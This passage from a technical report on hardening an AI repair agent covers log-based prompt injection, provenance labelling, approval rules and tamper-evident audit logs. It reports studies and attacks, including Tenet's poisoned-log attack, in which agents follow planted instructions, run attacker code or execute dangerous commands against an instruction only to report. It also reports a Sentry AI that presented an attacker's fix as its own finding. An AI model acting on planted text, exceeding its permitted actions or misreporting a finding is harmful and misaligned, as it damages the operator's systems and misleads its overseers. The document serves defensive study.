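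The security filters that cloud companies sell hardly helped. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

In August, the Israeli startup Tenet demonstrated a later attack that succeeded against Sonnet. A firewall blocks a malicious request and logs it word for word. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked request, the agent follows the instructions in it and redirects the company's web traffic to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* identifies the model as Sonnet 4.6.

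Both results can be right, because Shah used 32 fixed texts, while a determined attacker can keep rewriting. In one of Tenet's lab tests, an AI agent played the attacker and used each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. The tools and harness also differed. Tenet sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results, but Shah's score of zero is still not good evidence of immunity.

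Success rates vary just as widely in other studies. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.4 percent on three commercial models. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4 percent, but 8.4 percent of attacks still succeeded. Attacks that split the planted text across several entries, which evades filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. By contrast, the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a success rate of 16.1 percent over 2,250 runs on five open models.

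The closest evidence for newer models concerns source code rather than logs. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how text planted in a software library got coding agents running Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to execute an attacker's code while checking the library for security problems. None of these tests covers the models released in autumn 2026. Those models may resist such attacks better, but the shop would be unwise to rely on that.

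### Keeping the source of text visible

If hiding a field would make diagnosis too hard, the operator can show it to the model and mark where it came from. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, propose dividing each cloud log entry into fields that the cloud provider works out itself, such as the account that acted, and fields that the client supplies, such as file names and browser strings. The system would shorten and escape the client's fields, put clear boundaries around them and tell the model that they are data. The program that links related events would use only the provider's fields. So far, their prototype implements only this restriction on the linking program.

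Marking a field loses less information than replacing it, though shortening the field may cut off the part that explains a fault. Marking also protects less, because the model still reads the text. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, text that imitated the log's structure succeeded 17 percent of the time with or without marking.

The marks also have to stay with the text as the agent works. When an agent's history gets too long, the harness often has a model summarise it, and the summary may present a customer's claim as an established fact. Tenet exploited a similar weakness between two agents. An AI belonging to Sentry, a service that collects error reports, read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. The coding agent that had asked for the analysis trusted the finding and ran the attacker's code.

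Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend that the harness label each piece of text when a tool returns it and keep the label attached through every summary and stored memory. The label must be stored outside the text. In an experiment they cite, one planted line that imitated a statement of origin caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

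Labels can also make a diagnosis unusable. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one browser string makes the whole summary untrusted, and the agent can't act on it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Separate summaries make it harder for the model to connect a customer's request with the fault it caused, and tracking each claim takes more work.

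### Evidence the attacker didn't write

Before the agent proposes a repair, the harness can require evidence for the cause from a source that outsiders can't write text into. That evidence is independent of the log only if the same requests couldn't have produced both. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, the error count seemed to support the false diagnosis, but the attacker had caused those errors too.

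The agent should therefore test the proposed cause directly. If the cause given in an entry is an outdated web server, the agent can check which version is installed, whether the errors began when that version was installed, and whether a normal request fails. A burst of requests for pages that never existed would fit an attack better than a fault in the server.

Comparing several sources helps even when the attacker can write to one of them, because the others limit the damage. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs intrusions from several kinds of telemetry. When the attacker added forged network records amounting to 5 percent of a machine's daily total, the system's precision (the share of its findings that were correct) fell by 8.7 percentage points.

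An alert that stops after a repair is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, as with the floods that ended after each restart. It can mislead even without an attacker. *SREGym* (2026) reports that in 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting programs, without fixing the fault. The harness should check whether the fault is gone, and keep unconfirmed diagnoses out of the agent's memory and the nightly retraining.

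These checks take time while customers wait for pages to load. Some real faults leave only one trace, such as a single error message containing a customer's input. If the harness always requires a second source, the agent can't repair those faults and has to pass them to an engineer.

### Which repairs run without approval

The last protection assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. Shah recommends giving the agent only the tools it needs and having a separate program sort its commands by risk. Commands that only read would run at once, commands that change something would need approval, and the program would block changes to permissions and general-purpose shell commands. For the shop, the rules might look like this:

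| Action | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry and settings | Runs at once, with no connection to outside addresses | The agent can't look up a fault online |
| Add servers, up to a fixed number | Runs at once | A larger surge has to wait for the engineer |
| Restart the checkout | The engineer approves the exact action | Pages stay slow until she answers |
| Return to an earlier release | Needs approval, and only for releases on the shop's list | An unlisted release that would cure the fault is unavailable |
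| Add a software source, change permissions or run a free-form command | The agent's account can't do it | The engineer has to do some repairs and diagnostic tests by hand |

The rules need to cover the details of an action as well as its type. Of the three harmful repairs that Pasquini and colleagues tested, rolling back to an older version had the highest success rate, 93 percent, probably because engineers do it so often. Restricting rollbacks to a list of safe releases would block this attack, which a rule allowing any rollback would let through.

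A separate program has to enforce the rules, because an instruction to the model may not be enough. When Shah told the models to report their findings but not carry out repairs, seven of the eight ran planted commands in less than 2 percent of trials, but Llama did so in 30 percent. The rules are useful even without an attacker. Shah also gave the models harmless logs, some of which described repairs that engineers had already completed. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44 percent of those trials and Opus 4.6 in 18 percent.

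Tying an approval to exact arguments doesn't stop the engineer from approving a bad repair if she believes a false diagnosis. Her phone should therefore show where the evidence came from. If the only support for a rollback is text from an anonymous customer, she would learn more from being told that than from a well-written summary.

The agent also shouldn't stop work whenever it finds suspicious text, because then anyone who can send a request could switch it off during a real incident. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour lists this as one use of planted text, along with decoy investigations that waste the defenders' time. The harness can hide the suspicious field, alert the engineer and let the agent continue with the remaining evidence. Simple alarms, such as one for high memory use, should reach her without passing through the model.

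## Auditing the log and responding when a check fails

Consider again the customer who lost a basket and doubts the shop's statement that an engineer approves every restart. An auditor can judge the finished log in six steps:

1. Fix the claim, the period and the rule for reaching a verdict.
2. Obtain the public keys and the latest checkpoints from outside the shop.
3. Verify the signatures and the hash chain, and compare the log with the checkpoints.
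4. Look for messages that appear twice or had already expired.
5. Test the order and times of the entries that matter to the claim.
6. Compare the log with the second writer's record.

Zhao recommends that the auditor and the operator first agree on the rule, before examining any records, so that neither can choose a rule to suit the result. The idea comes from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which auditors ask beforehand whether they can obtain the evidence they need. This step can also make the later ones unnecessary. If nobody kept a record of approvals, for example, the auditor can report on the first day that the claim is undecidable. The agent's settings can't replace that record, because they show only what the agent could do.

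In the second step, the auditor gets the engineer's public key from the engineer and the newest checkpoint from the witnesses, because an operator who supplied both could choose a key and a checkpoint that fit a forged log.

A program can do most of steps 3 to 5 quickly. Step 6 takes longer because it needs records from other companies, and a person often has to explain each discrepancy. If somebody had edited forty commands, an auditor who started with step 6 might investigate forty mismatches before realising that the log had been altered. The auditor should still request the other companies' records at the start, because those companies may delete them in the meantime.

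An audit can continue after a check fails. Even if the shop's own log is useless as evidence, auditors may still be able to use the gateway's log and the approval service to prove that a restart had no approval.

### Seven changes to the shop's log

Suppose the shop seals its six entries with a plain hash chain, and outside witnesses cosign a checkpoint just after entry 6. The engineer's approval contains her signature and a nonce, and the hosting company's gateway records every command. Each change in the table applies to a separate copy of the log and happens after the checkpoint.

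| Change | First check that fails | Without an outside checkpoint | Without a second record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes 94 percent to 99 in entry 1 | Chain: entry 2 contains a different hash | Caught | Caught |
| Somebody deletes entry 2, the agent's proposal | Chain: entry 3 contains the hash of a missing entry | Caught | Caught |
| Somebody swaps entries 3 and 4 | Chain: the hashes are out of order | Caught | Caught |
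| An attacker replays the approval the following evening | Duplicates: the same nonce appears twice | Caught | Caught |
| An intruder cuts off entries 4 to 6 | Checkpoint: the log should have six entries | Passes until step 6, when the gateway shows the restart | Caught |
| The operator changes 94 percent to 99 and rebuilds the whole chain | Checkpoint: the latest hash is different | Passes | Caught |
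| The harness restarts the payment service and writes no entry | Second record: the gateway shows an extra restart | Caught | Passes |

An auditor with neither a checkpoint nor a second record would accept the last three logs. An auditor can't detect the rebuilt chain from the gateway's record, because the gateway records only commands and the operator changed a memory reading.

The replayed approval passes the chain check because the harness added it to the log in the normal way. The auditor can find the repeated nonce only if the log contains the whole signed message, not just "engineer approved". The original approval may also be older than the period under audit. The auditor should therefore check that each approval answers a challenge the harness issued for that restart, and that it had not expired.

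Step 5 isn't needed to detect any of the seven changes, because the chain check already catches the swap. It is meant for cases where the harness wrote the entries in a false order, or with false times, from the beginning.

The auditor can often save most of a damaged log by working backwards from the checkpoint. With $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$, the trusted value $h_6$ confirms both entry 6 and the copy of $h_5$ inside it, because nobody can find another pair with the same hash. That copy of $h_5$ then confirms entry 5 and $h_4$, and so on. In the first row of the table, this works down to entry 2 and only entry 1 fails. If somebody deleted entry 2, entries 3 to 6 pass, but nothing connects them to entry 1, so the auditor needs an older checkpoint to confirm entry 1.

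### The same changes as an acceptance test

The shop should try these changes before it puts the agent into service. Dos Santos (2026) describes a similar test in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, which concerns agents that attack a client's systems, with permission, to find security holes. The tester removes, alters and reorders entries, cuts off the end of the log and rebuilds the whole chain. They also substitute false evidence behind an entry and swap the token that authorised an action. The test doesn't include replayed or omitted actions.

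Dos Santos ran part of the test on NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos also develops. It detected altered, removed and reordered entries. But outside anchoring existed only as a design, so dos Santos rated the log as partly meeting the requirement. According to the framework, a log without anchoring should fail only when somebody rebuilds the whole chain. That is too optimistic, because detecting truncation also requires an outside checkpoint.

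Another test found a more serious fault. Dos Santos gave the harness a permit and then a main target that the permit didn't cover. The harness scanned the target anyway and logged the start of the job as "allow". Verifying every hash in that log would not reveal the missing permission. An acceptance test should therefore also attempt forbidden actions, and check that the server refuses them and that the log shows the refusal.

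The shop can run the test on a rehearsal in which it knows every event. The tester can make five of the changes by editing a copy of the log, and should make each one both with and without any keys the harness holds. The other two have to be made live. To test replay, the tester resends an old approval, and to test omission, the tester switches off logging for one command. The tester should also run the same checks on several untouched logs, because engineers will start to ignore a verifier that often raises false alarms.

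Zhao proposes a related experiment, which nobody has run yet, to test the auditors' verdicts. The tester would plant known violations, remove fields or whole records, and sign the shortened log again. The tester would then count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false accusations, and time each check.

### Failures without an attacker

A check can also fail because of an update, a crash or a clock.

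| Cause | What the auditor sees | What supports an innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new record format | Every entry after a software update fails | The verifier for the new format accepts them |
| Inconsistent serialisation | Entries with something in common fail, such as decimal numbers or accented names | The original bytes give the right hash |
| Key rotation | The chain holds, but signatures fail from one moment on | The key's owner confirms the new key and the date |
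| A clock correction | Times jump backwards while the chain holds | The time server's records show a correction of the same size |
| A lost batch | A run of numbers is missing | The second record contains the missing events |

Serialisation means turning a record into the bytes that the program hashes. One program may write `{"memory": 94.0, "service": "checkout"}` and another `{"service": "checkout", "memory": 94}`. The two lines mean the same thing but have different hashes. Sharif's log format prevents this by requiring one standard form, which fixes the field order and the number format. Keeping the original bytes also prevents the mismatch.

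If a check may have failed because of a format or serialisation problem, the auditor can write the entries in their original form and recompute the hash. A match with the hash in an outside checkpoint shows that their content hasn't changed since that checkpoint.

The other three explanations are easier to fake. An intruder who has stolen the old key can use it to sign an entry announcing a new one, so the auditor has to ask the key's owner whether the change is real. Sharif's draft requires the agent to add an entry describing the gap after a crash, but an intruder could write the same entry after deleting a batch. If no second record covers the gap, the auditor should treat claims that depend on it as undecidable and not accuse anybody.

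Sharif's draft also makes legitimate clock corrections look like tampering. Its verifier rejects any entry with an earlier time than the one before it, so a machine that sets a fast clock back has to wait until the clock passes the last logged time, write a false time or fail the check. It would be better to number the entries to record their order, and to log each correction with its size.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

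Customers can ask the shop to delete their personal data, but deleting anything that a hash covers breaks the chain. The tombstones in Sharif's draft make verifiers accept the break. Kodathala's gateway avoids the break by encrypting sensitive content. When a customer asks for erasure, it clears the encrypted content and leaves every row of the log in place.

One way to build this is to have the chain cover a hash of the encrypted content. Let $p_i$ be the part of entry $i$ without personal data, $x_i$ the personal part, and $K$ a key that the shop uses for one customer only:

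$$c_i = H(E_K(x_i)), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, p_i \,\|\, c_i)$$

To erase the data, the shop deletes $E_K(x_i)$ and $K$ but keeps $c_i$. A verifier can still compute $h_i$, and old backups of the encrypted content become unreadable, as long as no backup contains the key. The gateway's log and the second writer's ledger need the same arrangement, or the data will survive there.

Hashing the personal data without encrypting it would give much less protection. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and somebody with a good graphics card could hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches the stored hash. Sharif's draft, which stores hashes of what the agent read and wrote, warns that an entry can contain personal data even in hashed form.

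An operator could also use erasure to destroy evidence. The fields that the auditor's rule needs, such as the command, its target and the approval's nonce, should therefore be in $p_i$, with a pseudonym for the engineer. The shop should log each erasure as a new entry, with the reason and a signature from whoever authorised it. If a dispute has begun, the shop should get legal advice before erasing anything relevant, because EU data protection law makes an exception for data needed for a legal claim.

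### Responding to a failed check

Suppose the shop stores a checkpoint with outside witnesses every ten minutes. At noon on Thursday, an auditor finds that the log matches Tuesday's 02:10 checkpoint but not the 02:20 one, and no innocent explanation fits.

The shop should first preserve the evidence by copying the damaged log, the checkpoints and the second record to storage that its own administrators can't change, and by saving the harness's memory before anyone restarts the machine. Nobody should repair the original log. Sharif's draft requires operators to keep both the broken chain and any recovered data, and to note where the break is. For high-risk systems, an alert must reach the operator within an hour. If the intruder is still active, the shop may have to disconnect the machine or revoke keys before it has copied everything.

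Next, the investigators look for the last trustworthy checkpoint. The one from 02:10 proves only that nobody has changed the earlier entries since then. If the server's login records show that the intruder arrived at 01:35, the harness could have been writing false entries for 35 minutes before that checkpoint, so the last trustworthy one is from 01:30.

The shop then revokes every key that the harness held and creates new ones on a clean machine. Servers that have stored a permission also need to discard it. The IETF's draft on identity for agents requires them to enforce a revocation "without undue delay" and forbids them from using stored tokens once they are notified. A signature made with a key that was later stolen is still good evidence if a checkpoint or timestamp shows that the signature existed before the theft. Without that record, an auditor can't rule out that the thief made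 the signature and backdated it.

The shop cancels all open approvals, and until the investigation ends, the agent may propose repairs but not carry them out. Customers will wait longer for some repairs. The engineers also review what the agent has done since 01:35 on Tuesday, because it may have changed settings or gone back to an older release in response to a false entry.

Retraining stops too, and the shop has to go back to Monday's model, the newest it can trust. The runs at 03:00 on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday all used suspect entries or started from a model that had. Even if Thursday's new examples were clean, that model started from Wednesday's weights. A company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor can, would have to discard about fourteen models for the same three days.

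Restoring the model's weights isn't enough if the agent also keeps a memory of past incidents or a replay buffer. The shop has to restore those to their state before 01:35 on Tuesday and remove any summaries written since. It can then retrain the model on the older entries and on later ones that an independent record confirms. Monday's model will lack anything useful learned later in the week, so the engineers should test it against the software running now.

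### What the EU AI Act requires

Sources give different dates for the EU's logging rules because the law changed in 2026. The original AI Act would have applied Article 12 to the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and the March version of Sharif's draft gives that date. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

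Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The amendment also moved industrial machinery to a separate procedure. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

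An agent that serves as a safety component in an electricity grid or a water supply is a high-risk system because Annex III lists those uses, but an agent that restarts a web shop's checkout probably is not.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the rule, which requires that the automatic log be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article specifies the log's minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention hash chains, outside checkpoints or a second record. Sharif's March draft states that Article 12 requires following recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement.

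Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law requires something else. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system and requires them to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Sharif's draft recommends keeping logs for twelve months. Six may be too short for a model that retrains on its own records, since investigators may need to trace a fault to older data.

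The EU's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises directly to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary. An operator who gives the Office incorrect or incomplete information can be fined.

### Technical standards

The IETF's working draft on identity for agents, called AIMS, goes further than the law. It began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and an IETF working group adopted it in September. The July text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires lasting, "tamper-evident" audit logs of authorisation decisions. Each organisation's security policy determines how long to keep them.

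AIMS lists seven things that the log must record:

- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier for the request
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause

As Zhao points out, this list includes the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. An entry could show that the agent had permission to add servers without showing whether it added one or four. AIMS is also an unfinished Internet-Draft and creates no legal duty.

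Standards bodies are still working out the details of AI logging. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and that a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. *AIVS* (2026), an IETF draft, says that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI, requires event logging but doesn't define a format, and that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework doesn't prescribe one either. NIST's draft guide to AI documentation, published in July, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to later work.

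A log could comply with Article 12 and still reveal none of the seven changes, because the article doesn't require a seal. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including data poisoning, but doesn't say how to protect a log. Under AIMS, the result depends on what counts as tamper-evident. Sharif's draft uses the term for a plain hash chain, which reveals the edited entry, the deleted entry and the swap. The other four changes could go undetected. AIMS recommends that monitoring systems look for replay, but it doesn't require the approval's nonce in the log, an outside checkpoint or a second record.
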